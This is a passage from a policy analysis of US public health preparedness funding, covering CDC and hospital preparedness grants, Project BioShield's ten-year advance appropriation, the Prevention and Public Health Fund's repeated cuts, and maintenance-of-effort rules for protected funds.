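The $305 million covers a wider group of health care readiness programmes, including four regional disaster partnerships, so the apparent recovery after 2020 is misleading. Hospital grants alone came to $240 million in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. That is 52% less in cash terms, and 72% less after inflation, than the $498 million HHS awarded early in the programme (HHS, 2003).

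The largest single cut came in fiscal 2014, when the hospital programme lost $100 million, about a third of its budget. HHS's *2013 budget in brief* had already requested about the reduced amount, $255 million, which is what the programme was receiving by 2015. In fiscal 2020 Congress voted $275.5 million, more than the $257.6 million the White House had requested.

The two programmes awarded a total of about $840 million in fiscal 2014, according to Relias Media's *Federal funding drops for hospital disaster preparedness*, and $894 million in fiscal 2024. The total rose 6% in cash terms, but its purchasing power fell by about 20%.

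Still, Congress kept funding both programmes through annual appropriations for more than twenty years, including long periods without a major outbreak. Their funding gradually eroded, however, and a protected fund will have the same problem if its payments do not rise with inflation.

### Which year was the peak?

*Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* (Watson, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) puts the state programme's peak in fiscal 2006, but CDC's budget line was highest in fiscal 2003.

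The sources differ because the budget line covers what Congress appropriated for state and local preparedness, excluding the pandemic flu supplements, while Watson and colleagues' date matches the grants CDC awarded. CDC's *Mobilizing State by State* lists those grants for 2002 to 2007. They reached $991 million in 2006, including $225 million for pandemic flu, and were $970 million in 2003, including $100 million for smallpox preparedness. Without one-off money, the awards were highest in 2002, at $918 million.

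Fiscal 2003 is the best choice for the peak year. The budget line was highest that year, both in cash and after inflation. Total awards were also highest after adjusting for inflation, at $1,654 million in 2024 dollars, compared with $1,543 million in 2006.

The choice of baseline year affects how severe the later cuts look. Watson and colleagues report that funding had fallen by 40% from its 2006 peak, but that peak included flu money that nobody had promised to continue. Measured against the regular 2006 awards alone, the fall would be about 22%.

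### What happened to staff and capability

Federal preparedness money for state and local health departments fell by more than 38% after inflation between fiscal 2005 and 2012. As this money shrank, local departments cut back, and 23% of them had reduced or eliminated their emergency preparedness programmes in a 2011 survey (Vielot and Horney, 2014, *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management*). Only clinical services were cut as often.

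The recession could also explain the cuts in preparedness staff. State and local tax revenue was falling at the same time, and more than a dozen states eliminated emergency management posts or put staff on unpaid leave. Nearly 60% of states had trouble finding the matching money required for a separate federal emergency management grant. Health departments might have cut preparedness staff even if CDC's grant had stayed the same.

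Watson and colleagues link the loss of more than 51,000 jobs at local health departments since 2008 to the declining grants. Cuts to the grants can explain only a small share of these losses, because the figure covers every kind of public health job and the state programme fully or partly funds only about 6,000 preparedness staff.

Evidence about the hospital programme is more direct. According to Trust for America's Health (2018), ASPR's analysis found that the cuts had slowed work on new capabilities and made earlier progress impossible to sustain. ASPR runs the programme and Trust for America's Health lobbies for it, so both had reasons to stress the damage. The finding is still plausible, because hospitals have to keep training new staff.

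Vielot and Horney interviewed six people in North Carolina counties that had combined the job of public health preparedness coordinator with emergency management or a similar role. At least one county had done so because its health department could not pay for a full-time coordinator. Most of the six thought their emergency plans had improved or would improve, because one person was now writing plans that two offices used to write separately. But they were judging their own work, and their counties had an average of 71,000 people. One also said that budget cuts would leave many newcomers without critical training.

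A stronger test would compare places that lost money with similar places that did not. Few such comparisons are possible with these grants, because almost every state's award rose and fell in the same years.

HHS has also stopped collecting the most useful data. CDC and ASPR have defined 15 capabilities for public health and four for health care, such as testing for a new pathogen on a large scale. Grant rules issued in 2019 required recipients to assess themselves against these every year. The two agencies dropped the assessment in 2024 to reduce paperwork, and GAO found that they now instead track whether recipients complete the required activities. CDC officials pointed out that capabilities are hard to measure in a standard way because each place faces different threats, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency collects capability reports every year from the places it funds.

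A health department can complete all 103 tasks and still be unable to test enough samples in an outbreak. Officials in three of the eight jurisdictions that GAO interviewed worried that scarce money would go to the required activities and some capabilities would be neglected. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to start collecting the information again.

### The grants when COVID-19 arrived

The grants had improved readiness somewhat by early 2020. According to Watson and colleagues, CDC reported that nearly all health departments could mobilise staff and distribute drugs and vaccines in an emergency, which was not true before 2001. During the pandemic, states used the money for laboratories, surveillance and salaries, and to help hospitals handle the surge of patients.

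Hospitals were less ready. Barnett and colleagues list failures in managing the surge, distributing protective equipment and sharing information between hospitals, all of which were the coalitions' responsibility. About 85% of hospitals belonged to a coalition, but it was unclear how much they took part. Barnett and colleagues consider the coalitions' national effect uncertain, despite local successes.

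They blame the shrinking budget, but they also describe a design problem that more money might not fix. The grants go to health departments, which cannot make private hospitals cooperate and often cover a different area from a hospital's network. Paying hospitals or an independent regional body directly might work better. Smaller grants make the problem worse because they give hospitals less reason to take part.

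The grants were much smaller than what the government spent once the pandemic began. The CARES Act of 2020 gave hospitals and other health care providers more than $130 billion, roughly 470 times that year's $275.5 million budget for the hospital programme. A larger programme might not have saved most of that money, since much of the cost of a pandemic is unavoidable. But the programme's budget, less than a dollar per American, was too little to prepare the whole hospital system for a surge on that scale.

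### Level budgets and lost staff in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half for fiscal 2026 and reducing ASPR's health care readiness programmes. Congress rejected most of these cuts. The budget law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 provided about $9.2 billion for CDC, including $735 million for the state grants, and a separate $307 million for hospital preparedness, according to *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026). The state grants received the same cash amount as in 2023, so inflation reduced their value further.

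Although CDC's funding stayed essentially flat, the agency had about 3,600 fewer employees in May 2026 than at the end of fiscal 2024, a drop of roughly 28%, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). That implies a fall from nearly 13,000 people to a little over 9,000. HHS had eliminated thousands of posts in a series of layoffs in 2025, then reinstated some of the staff.

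After Congress approves preparedness money, CDC staff must write the grant rules, approve each state's plan, release the money on time and give technical help. State officials have to hire people, who need training before they are of much use in an outbreak. Congress sets the amount, but the later steps depend on federal staff, most of whom the administration controls.

Jeffrey Ekoma of the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) explained in McGill (2026), *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system*, that health departments have to lay off workers when federal money does not arrive on schedule. Even if the full grant arrives months later and the accounts show that the government paid everything it promised, some of the staff will have left. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, said that local officials no longer assume that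 budgeted money will stay in the budget. They had good reason to doubt it after HHS cancelled COVID-19 grants in March 2025.

There is no published figure for how much preparedness the country lost with the 3,600 employees. Some worked on chronic disease or other subjects outside preparedness, and a smaller agency might in principle run the same grants more efficiently. Trust for America's Health reports interrupted grants, late funding and weaker technical support, which suggests that this has not happened so far. CDC and ASPR ended their capability assessment in 2024, so they have no regular measure for comparing preparedness before and after the cuts.

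ASTHO's *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* notes that Congress has not renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which authorises both programmes. This adds to the uncertainty, although Congress has kept funding the grants.

For fiscal 2027 the administration has again proposed large cuts, including $356 million from ASPR, about a tenth of its budget. Trust for America's Health calculates that funding for the work traditionally done by CDC and a small sister agency would fall by $2.86 billion, or 31%, even counting money that would move with programmes to other parts of HHS. State and local preparedness would be among the areas cut substantially. In July 2026, experts expected Congress to miss the 30 September budget deadline and rely on temporary funding laws.

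Trust for America's Health wants Congress to require prompt payment of grants and to bar officials from delaying or ending them for reasons unrelated to the law or to a recipient's performance. Such rules would address delays and cancellations that longer-term funding does not prevent. Even if Congress had voted ten years of state grants in advance, CDC would still have needed staff to award them.

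## Project BioShield: ten years of money voted in advance

Congress votes on the grants for health departments and hospitals one year at a time. For vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attack, it instead voted $5.593 billion in a single law on 1 October 2003, to last until the end of fiscal 2013. Project BioShield, the programme that spent this advance appropriation, is a good test of how long such a commitment lasts once later Congresses want the money for something else.

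### A market with one customer

Anthrax rarely infects people and smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a treatment for either disease and then have almost nobody to sell it to. The main possible buyer is the federal government, which keeps drugs, vaccines and equipment for emergencies in the Strategic National Stockpile. Before BioShield, companies could not know whether the government would want a finished product or what it would pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), drug industry representatives blamed the shortage of treatments on the lack of a commercial market.

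BioShield lets HHS sign a purchase contract while a product is still in development. The Department of Homeland Security must first determine that an agent, such as the anthrax bacterium, is a material threat to national security. HHS then decides what the country needs and, with White House approval, signs a contract that fixes the quantity and the price. HHS could originally sign up to eight years before expected delivery, and Congress extended the limit to ten years in 2013. HHS may buy a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, if the data suggest that approval will follow within the same period.

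Such a contract removes the risk that nobody will buy a successful drug, but at first companies still bore the full risk that the drug would fail, because HHS could pay only on delivery. In December 2006 Congress let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value earlier, as the company reached agreed milestones. Under a hypothetical $400 million contract, a company could receive up to $200 million during development and the rest on delivery.

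The advance appropriation made these promises believable. A company that started work in 2005 might not deliver until 2012, and without money set aside, its payment would have depended on the Congress of 2012. Lawmakers therefore put the whole sum into a special reserve fund and released it in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's June 2007 report *Project BioShield*, $890 million became available in fiscal 2004, $2.528 billion in 2005 and $2.175 billion in 2009. HHS could carry unspent money forward until 2013. Congress did not adjust these amounts for inflation, so a dollar from the fund bought about 19% less in 2013 than in 2004.

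### The VaxGen contract

In November 2004 HHS signed the first and largest BioShield contract, agreeing to pay the biotechnology company VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough to give 25 million people three doses each. VaxGen was supposed to start deliveries by the end of 2006, but technical problems repeatedly delayed it, and HHS cancelled the contract that December. Critics said HHS should never have chosen a company with weak finances and a record of failed products. VaxGen reportedly blamed HHS for changing its requirements.

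The pay-on-delivery rule protected taxpayers. VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which it had spent on security upgrades HHS required, and the rest became available for other purchases. But after two years the country had no new vaccine. Meanwhile, HHS had been buying an older anthrax vaccine from another company at about $24 a dose, twice VaxGen's price.

Many members of Congress had concluded that a guaranteed market did too little for companies that had promising laboratory results but no finished product. The law of December 2006 that introduced milestone payments also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office within HHS that pays companies for late-stage development, including clinical trials. BARDA took over the BioShield contracts. Critics objected that officials would choose which products to develop and that taxpayers would bear losses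 that investors used to bear. VaxGen's failure does not show which side was right, because its problems were partly technical and earlier payments might only have made the failure more expensive.

### What HHS bought

HHS had committed $3.309 billion to countermeasures by the time the advance appropriation expired. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report. The anthrax total includes the $2 million that VaxGen kept.

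| Threat | Products | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | The older vaccine and two antibody treatments | 1,456 |
| Smallpox | A vaccine for people who cannot safely take the standard one, and an antiviral drug | 1,085 |
| Botulinum toxin | An antitoxin | 476 |
| Radiation | Potassium iodide, drugs that clear radioactive particles from the body, and blood-cell growth factors | 234 |
| Nerve agents | A drug against seizures | 58 |

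The early purchases hardly needed BioShield. Every contract that companies had completed by mid-2007 was for a product that required no further development, and the Congressional Research Service could not see why HHS had not bought these products through ordinary procurement. Later contracts came closer to what Congress had intended. Raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment, and the botulinum antitoxin both entered the stockpile before the FDA had approved them, and the FDA approved them by March 2013.

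No large biological attack has tested these stocks, so readiness is hard to judge. The clearest evidence concerns Ebola, which Homeland Security declared a material threat in September 2006. When the West African epidemic struck in 2014, BioShield had still bought no Ebola vaccine or treatment, possibly because no product was far enough along to buy. About 90% of the money had gone to countermeasures for anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin.

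HHS could use BioShield contracts only against threats on Homeland Security's list, which in 2014 included neither influenza nor any coronavirus. In June 2009, as H1N1 spread, President Obama asked Congress to let HHS use the fund for influenza countermeasures. Congress refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's May 2011 review, *Project BioShield*. The narrow rule reserved the money for its original purpose, but it also kept HHS from using it in the H1N1 pandemic.

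### Was it a raid?

Congress nevertheless took a great deal of money out of the fund. The table below uses the Congressional Research Service's 2014 count, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Cancelled | Moved to BARDA | Moved to basic research | Moved to pandemic influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | 0 | 275 | 0 | 137 |
| 2010 | 0 | 305 | 304 | 0 |
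| 2011 | 0 | 415 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 0 | 415 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 | 0 | 415 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 1,825 | 304 | 137 |

The removals add up to $2.291 billion, or 41% of the original appropriation. Most of this money still went to biodefence, because BARDA received $1.825 billion of it and spent it on developing countermeasures against the same kinds of threat. The other $466 million, 8% of the original fund, was cancelled or went to basic research and influenza.

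Even 8% probably overstates the loss. The $25 million of cancellations came from small percentage cuts across many programmes, which were not aimed at BioShield. The $304 million went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which spent some of it on biodefence research but did not track how much. Work on pandemic influenza is also preparedness, even if it was outside this fund's purpose.

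The transfers to BARDA still changed what Congress had promised. The fund was meant to pay for finished products, but a third of it now went to research that might fail. Industry representatives said the transfers made it harder for companies to raise capital because the market no longer looked guaranteed, but companies with BARDA contracts also needed to raise less.

A more innocent explanation for the transfers is that HHS was spending slowly and lawmakers were matching the fund to what it could buy. Congress had expected HHS to commit about $560 million a year, but by 2011 the average was only $320 million. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, if Congress had left the fund alone, HHS would have had to commit $1 billion a year from 2011 to 2013 to use it up.

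I would be wrong, however, to treat every unspent dollar as surplus.

Products become ready at uneven intervals, and a ten-year fund should still have money in its seventh year. HHS eventually committed everything Congress left in the account. It made five awards in September 2013, the last month before the money expired. More products may have matured by then, or officials may have been hurrying to beat the deadline.

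The nearest thing to a raid on BioShield's money was a failed attempt in July 2010. The House of Representatives passed a spending bill with $10 billion to prevent teacher layoffs, and chose to take up to $2 billion from reserves for bioterrorism and pandemic influenza as an offset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bioterrorism experts condemn a move to cut reserve money* (2010). A spokesman for the committee chairman behind the bill pointed out that HHS had spent nothing from BioShield in nearly a year. The White House did not object to the cut, and said the programme had shown "limited success" in attracting private developers. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported that some critics called the programme a boondoggle.

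Seventeen senators, including two Republicans who had helped write the 2004 law, signed a letter against the cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators slam plan to slash anti-bioterrorism funds* (2010). The Senate rejected the cut, and the final law left the fund intact. Three business associations, BIO, NVCA and TechNet (2010), praised the Senate's decision.

Proposals to use the money for other purposes had mixed success. Senators reportedly considered using it to settle lawsuits over American Indian trust funds and discrimination by the Department of Agriculture. For fiscal 2010, the House wanted $500 million for basic research, which the president had not requested, and the final transfer was $304 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. For fiscal 2011, Congress refused to move $200 million into a new investment company for medical technology.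 The next year the White House asked to move up to $765 million, and Congress allowed $415 million.

### Would BARDA have got the money anyway?

BARDA's funding looks at least partly like supplanting. The law that created BARDA authorised $1.07 billion for it for fiscal 2006 to 2008, according to *Congress passes public health preparedness bill*, a report published at the time by the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Congress also set up a separate account for development work, but repeatedly filled it with money from BioShield.

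Congress moved $415 million from BioShield to BARDA in each of fiscal 2011, 2012 and 2013. In fiscal 2014, after the advance appropriation had ended, it gave BARDA the same amount directly. Lawmakers evidently wanted that much development work and were willing to fund it from the yearly budget when they had to. If they would have done so in the earlier years too, up to $1.245 billion of BioShield's money replaced yearly spending without adding to preparedness.

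One year's appropriation is not enough to prove this. Congress gave BioShield only $255 million in fiscal 2014, so it may have paid for BARDA partly by buying fewer finished products. The $580 million that BARDA received in 2009 and 2010 is even harder to judge, because BARDA was new and had no settled budget. Still, total funding did not collapse immediately after the advance money ended. The two programmes together received $670 million in 2014, compared with an average of $559 million a year in the original appropriation.

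### Advance money or yearly votes

BioShield's $255 million was less than half of the $560 million a year that Congress had authorised for fiscal 2014 to 2018 ($2.8 billion in total), but the White House had asked for only $250 million. Congress let HHS keep the money until it was spent, an advantage the old fund also had. The 2013 law also let the health secretary make transfers like the earlier ones without a new vote, moving up to $1.4 billion of the five-year total to BARDA.

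Companies wanted another advance appropriation. Their managers compare a possible anthrax drug with other investments, and outside investors ask who will pay for it in eight years. Knowing how much money they will have also makes it easier for officials to plan purchases. They may need hundreds of millions of dollars in a year when several products become ready, and none the next year.

The defence department and NASA, however, manage complicated multi-year purchases with yearly appropriations. If HHS can keep unspent money, it can save in a slow year for an expensive one. Yearly votes also give elected legislators a regular chance to stop a programme that performs badly or to meet a more urgent need. BioShield's early record gave Congress good reason to want that control, though yearly votes also let it neglect a programme that works.

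Congress keeps that control under an advance appropriation, because a later Congress can always pass a law to cancel or move the money. But the burden of winning a vote shifts from the fund's supporters to its opponents. In 2010 the opponents had a House majority and no objection from the White House, but lost because the Senate would not agree. In 2014 the advance money ran out, so nobody had to pass a cut, and BioShield got whatever its supporters could secure in that year's budget.

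A longer fund gives later Congresses more money that they may be tempted to spend on other things, and more time in which to do so. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service suggested a compromise in which Congress would vote money in advance for more than one year but fewer than the four then remaining in the authorisation. This would have given companies less than they wanted, since their contracts could run for ten years, but it might have left a smaller balance to divert.

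BioShield's funding eventually recovered under yearly votes. Its appropriation reached $780 million in fiscal 2022, $820 million in 2023 and $825 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to the *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025), in which the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, asked for $1 billion. The 2024 appropriation was worth about $564 million in 2009 dollars, close to the yearly average of the original fund. But a company deciding in 2014 whether to start developing a new drug could not have counted on that recovery.

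### Who replaces the expired stock?

The advance appropriation paid mainly for first purchases, but vaccines expire and have to be replaced. To keep at least 10 million doses of anthrax vaccine in stock from 2006 to 2011, HHS had to buy 29 million. BioShield paid for the vaccine until 2007. In September 2008, HHS signed a $405 million contract for another 14.5 million doses and charged it to the Strategic National Stockpile's yearly budget.

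CDC, which ran the stockpile at the time, did not generally receive extra money to maintain and replace what BioShield had bought. BioShield's protected fund therefore created permanent costs for CDC's stockpile budget, which was not protected. BioShield sometimes paid to replace anthrax and smallpox products, but this left less money for new products.

HHS has found some ways to reduce the cost. It shares anthrax vaccine with the military, which can use doses before they expire. For products that hospitals also buy, a manufacturer can hold the government's reserve and rotate it through normal sales. The FDA can test some drugs and extend their expiry dates, but its programme does not cover vaccines or antitoxins, which include many of BioShield's most expensive purchases.

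The cost of replacing former BioShield products has since grown. ASPR, the preparedness office that now runs both BARDA and the stockpile, estimates in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that replacing them would cost $142 million in fiscal 2026 and $784 million in fiscal 2027. If the stockpile's whole budget stayed at the $750 million the president requested for 2026, it could not cover even these products in 2027. ASPR warns that products without other customers may disappear, wasting the public money spent developing them.

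The government released about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out fine airborne particles, from the stockpile during the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the stockpile had only about 12 million masks that were still in date. The case for spending the yearly budget on masks was weak because hospitals can buy them commercially, whereas a smallpox drug may have no buyer except the government.

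### A plan for $53.5 billion

On 15 July 2026 ASPR published a much larger set of figures for countermeasures, in a multiyear budget. It covers research, development, purchases and stocks at ASPR, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), CDC and the FDA, all parts of HHS. The table gives its totals for fiscal 2027 to 2029 in billions of dollars.

| Agency or programme | Estimated need | At flat funding | Gap |
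|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield | 33.2 | 5.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 6.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| NIH | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| CDC | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| FDA | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 53.5 | 20.0 | 33.5 |

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* first put the total at $53.3 billion, but the agencies' own figures add up to $53.5 billion. "Flat" funding here means three more years at the level the president requested for fiscal 2026. For the stockpile, that level is nearly a quarter below the $980 million it received in 2025.

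BARDA accounts for most of the gap. Its budget would rise almost eightfold, from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. HHS took a decade to commit $3.3 billion through BioShield, so BARDA seems unlikely to spend such an increase well at once. BARDA now does far more than it did then, including work on influenza and domestic manufacturing, but it would still need staff to write the contracts and companies able to carry them out.

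The estimates are also not a pure measure of need. ASPR reduced its earlier figures for four anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products because they did not match past appropriations or existing manufacturing. NIH acknowledges that, after a change in its priorities, its numbers overstate the relevant research. Prashant Yadav, a health supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document does not set out a cohesive plan.

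HHS cannot sign contracts against the multiyear budget, because it is a plan and puts no money into any account. The 2003 law put $5.593 billion into an account for officials to commit to companies, and a later Congress had to act to take it back. The agencies prepared the multiyear budget without regard to competing priorities, and ASPR states that it "does not substitute for requested levels in the President's Budget", which is itself only a request until Congress votes.

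The law requires a new five-year plan by 15 March every year. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024) appeared in March 2024, but the next one came out more than two years later, when the first of the five years it covers was already over. Under the new plan, BARDA would receive an extra $12 billion in fiscal 2027, but the administration has asked Congress to cut ASPR's budget for that year.

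## The US Prevention and Public Health Fund: money written into permanent law

Unlike BioShield's advance appropriation, which ended after ten years, the Prevention and Public Health Fund has no end date. Congress created it in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) and made it mandatory spending, which needs no yearly vote. The law provided $500 million for fiscal 2010, rising in steps to $2 billion a year from 2015 onward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), a Senate committee had proposed $80 billion for the first ten years, but the final law included $15 billion.

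Little of this money is for pandemics. The fund covers prevention of all kinds, including childhood vaccination, help for smokers who want to quit, and removing lead from homes. The clearest preparedness item is a CDC programme for epidemiology and laboratory capacity, which received $40 million from the fund in both fiscal 2014 and 2024, although the 2024 sum bought about a quarter less after inflation. The fund, which has run for sixteen years, matters here because it is a permanent appropriation, the strongest protection Congress can give to a sum of money short of amending the Constitution.

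### Five cuts

Congress has amended the fund five times, each time reducing the total it would pay. Most of the cuts offset other spending in the same law. The sums below come from comparing the yearly amounts before and after each law.

| Law | Cut to the fund | First year at $2 billion | What the savings helped to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, March 2010 | None | 2015 | |
| Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act, February 2012 | $6.25 billion | 2022 | Sparing doctors a 27% cut in their fees from Medicare, the public insurance for older people |
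| 21st Century Cures Act, December 2016 | $3.5 billion | 2025 | Medical research, work at the FDA and grants against opioid addiction |
| Stopgap budget law, December 2017 | $0.75 billion | 2025 | A few months of children's health insurance and community health centres |
| Bipartisan Budget Act, February 2018 | $1.35 billion | 2028 | Longer extensions of health programmes, including the same health centres |
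| Consolidated Appropriations Act, December 2022 | $1.1 billion | 2030 | Part of a large package of health measures attached to the yearly budget |

The cuts add up to $12.95 billion. The last cut is the hardest to link to specific spending, because the 2022 law ran to thousands of pages. It also included Senators Murray and Burr's preparedness bill, so the same law reorganised the health agencies for the next pandemic and reduced their permanent funding.

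Congress took nearly all the money from future years. When it cut the fund's 2018 payment in February 2012, no health department had a grant that depended on that payment, so the cut caused no immediate job losses. The 2018 law even increased the agencies' budgets at first. It gave back $400 million for fiscal 2019 to 2021 but took $1.75 billion from 2022 to 2027, leaving a later Congress to deal with the loss.

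A permanent fund is unusually exposed to cuts that pay for other legislation. Budget rules generally require lawmakers to match new mandatory spending or tax cuts with savings, usually counted over ten years. Ordinary CDC money offers few such savings because Congress has not yet approved it for future years, but the fund always had up to $20 billion in the next ten years' projections. BioShield's balance shrank as HHS signed contracts, while each new year added another $2 billion that lawmakers could take from the fund.

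### Sequestration and the insurance money of 2013

The fund also loses money every year to sequestration, a set of automatic percentage cuts that Congress enacted in 2011 to reduce the deficit. The cuts apply to most mandatory programmes that the law does not exempt. They took $671 million from the fund between fiscal 2013 and 2023, and $87 million, or 5.7%, in 2026.

In the first four years, the health secretary decided how to divide the money. The law required only that it go to "prevention, wellness, and public health activities", and the Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund* found no definition of those words in federal law. In fiscal 2013, the secretary moved $454 million, almost half of that year's money, to the agency that runs Medicare, to help people enrol in the new insurance marketplaces. CDC's share fell from $809 million to $463 million.

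HHS argued that enrolment counted as prevention because insured people get more screening and earlier treatment. That is a defensible reading of a vague law, but it is very unlikely that the fund's supporters had this in mind in 2010, and both they and the fund's opponents objected. Under the purpose test, the $454 million was a loss, and it required no new legislation.

Congress responded by taking over the allocation. Since fiscal 2014 its yearly budget laws have listed the amount for each programme and barred HHS from moving any of it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group, pointed out in *The Spurious Rationale for Killing the Public Health Fund* that officials now had less freedom with the fund than with ordinary appropriations. The secretary had used the fund partly for new programmes, such as a $226 million grant scheme for healthier neighbourhoods.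 Congress ended that scheme and mostly funded existing programmes.

### How much arrived

The 2010 law appropriated $23.0 billion for fiscal 2010 to 2023. Agencies received $12.278 billion, or 53%. Of the $10.7 billion difference, the amendments cut $10.05 billion and sequestration cut the rest.

However, agencies received 95% of the money provided under the law in force each year, and sequestration explains the other 5%. The permanent appropriation paid nearly the full amount every year, including during shutdowns and when budgets were late, but it could not prevent Congress from changing the statute.

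Inflation further reduced the value of the payments. The law does not adjust them for rising prices because the original schedule included growth, which the amendments removed. The $943 million that agencies received in 2023 bought about 29% less than the $1 billion they received in fiscal 2012.

The statutory amount has since risen to $1.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.525 billion in 2026, of which $1.438 billion remained after sequestration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026). From 2010 to 2026, agencies received about $16.2 billion of the original $29 billion, or 56%. The law now provides $1.525 billion for 2027 and $1.725 billion for each of the next two years, unless Congress again cuts the fund to offset other spending. Murphy's article for the state health officials' association, *An Ounce of Prevention (and Public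 Health Fund) Is Worth a Pound* (2025), put the total for fiscal 2025 to 2030 at $9.8 billion before sequestration.

### Did the fund add anything?

Public health groups have long complained that the fund was supplanting yearly appropriations.

The Congressional Research Service tested the complaint on CDC, which received most of the fund's money. It converted the agency's core budgets for fiscal 2005 to 2023, including money from the fund, to 2023 dollars using the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices. It left out emergency supplementals and large separate programmes such as free vaccines for children, because these rise and fall for other reasons. CDC's core budget rose from $9.45 billion in 2009 to $9.62 billion in 2010, when the first transfers arrived, and never exceeded that level in the years through 2023. The fund supplied between 7.3% and 12.7% of the budget each year from 2011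 to 2023. Ordinary funding must therefore have shrunk, after inflation, by at least as much as the fund's contribution grew from 2010.

This is strong evidence that the law did not achieve its stated aim of an "expanded and sustained national investment". It is weaker evidence that the fund caused the shrinkage, because the calculation compares CDC with its own past and cannot show what Congress would have done without the fund. From 2011, legal limits on ordinary spending also squeezed agencies that had no protected fund. Without the fund, CDC might have lost the same ordinary money and ended up a tenth smaller.

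The limits also gave lawmakers a motive to replace ordinary funding with money from the fund. That money did not count against the limits, so every dollar it contributed to an existing CDC programme freed a dollar of ordinary funding for something else.

Two recent increases come closer to a direct test, because permanent law had fixed their timing and size years earlier. In fiscal 2024, CDC's money from the fund rose from $903 million to $1,186 million, but its core budget fell slightly. Most of the increase went to the immunisation programme. The fund paid for 61% of that programme in 2023 and, by Murphy's figures, all of it in 2024, but its total funding stayed at about $680 million.

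In fiscal 2026 CDC's money from the fund rose by another $212 million. Congress cut the agency's ordinary appropriation by $232 million, from $7,938 million to $7,706 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The offset is clearest in chronic disease prevention, where the fund's contribution rose from $241 million to $449 million but the total barely changed, from $1,434 million to $1,433 million.

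On paper this is almost complete supplanting. But lawmakers who wanted to refuse the White House's proposed cuts that year may have found it easier because the fund supplied $212 million that they did not have to vote for. If so, the fund protected CDC's total without raising it, which is useful but far less than the 2010 law promised.

### Other earmarked health money

The same substitution often occurs in the many countries where governments reserve taxes or grants for health. In *Earmarking for health* (2017), a review for the World Health Organization, Cashin, Sparkes and Bloom found that governments frequently cut other health funding as the reserved revenue came in, so total health funding rose by less than the earmark or rose only for a while.

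The best-known estimate comes from a study of foreign aid, *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010), which compared health aid with governments' own health spending from 1995 to 2006. Each dollar of aid to a government was associated with a fall of $0.43 to $1.14 in its health spending from its own revenue. Batniji and Bendavid reanalysed the data two years later and found that the result depended heavily on outliers and doubtful observations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and poor countries' spending data were too patchy to settle it.

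Some earmarks do add money. In 2012 the Philippines raised its tobacco and alcohol taxes and reserved most of the new revenue for health, and the health department's budget more than doubled within four years. The taxes raised a lot of money quickly, and the government had a reason to let total health spending rise because it was trying to extend health insurance to the poor. The American fund, by contrast, drew on general revenue, and after 2011 most of Congress was trying to spend less.

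### Making ordinary funding a condition

The usual remedy is a maintenance-of-effort rule, which makes protected money conditional on ordinary funding staying at or above a set level. The 2010 law has a weak version, which directs the secretary to use the fund "to increase funding, over the fiscal year 2008 level". That level is not adjusted for inflation, so it gets easier to meet as prices rise, and the clause sets no penalty. The clause also applies to the secretary's transfers, whereas Congress decides the ordinary budget.

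An effective rule against cutting the yearly budget needs a penalty, but the penalty can make cuts more attractive to the finance ministry it was meant to restrain. Suppose a country's laboratories receive $50 million from the yearly budget and $50 million from a protected fund, and the ministry wants to save $20 million. With no rule, it cuts the yearly money to $30 million, and the laboratories still receive $80 million in total. With a strict rule, the same cut also stops the fund's payment, so the laboratories receive only $30 million. If both sums come from the treasury, the ministry saves $70 million instead of $20 million.

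The rule works better when someone else provides the protected money. A federal government can require states to maintain their own spending as a condition of a grant, so a state that cuts its spending loses grant money. CDC's preparedness grants have this condition, which compares a state's spending with its average over the previous two years.

The FDA's user fees are the most developed American example. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees to review their products, which fund extra reviewers to speed up decisions. The companies did not want their fees to replace tax money, and the law contains two conditions, often called triggers, to prevent this. First, the FDA must refund the fees for any year in which its ordinary appropriation for salaries and expenses, excluding fees, is lower than in fiscal 1997 after adjusting for inflation. Second, it must spend at least as much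 from ordinary funds on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation, though the law allows small shortfalls.

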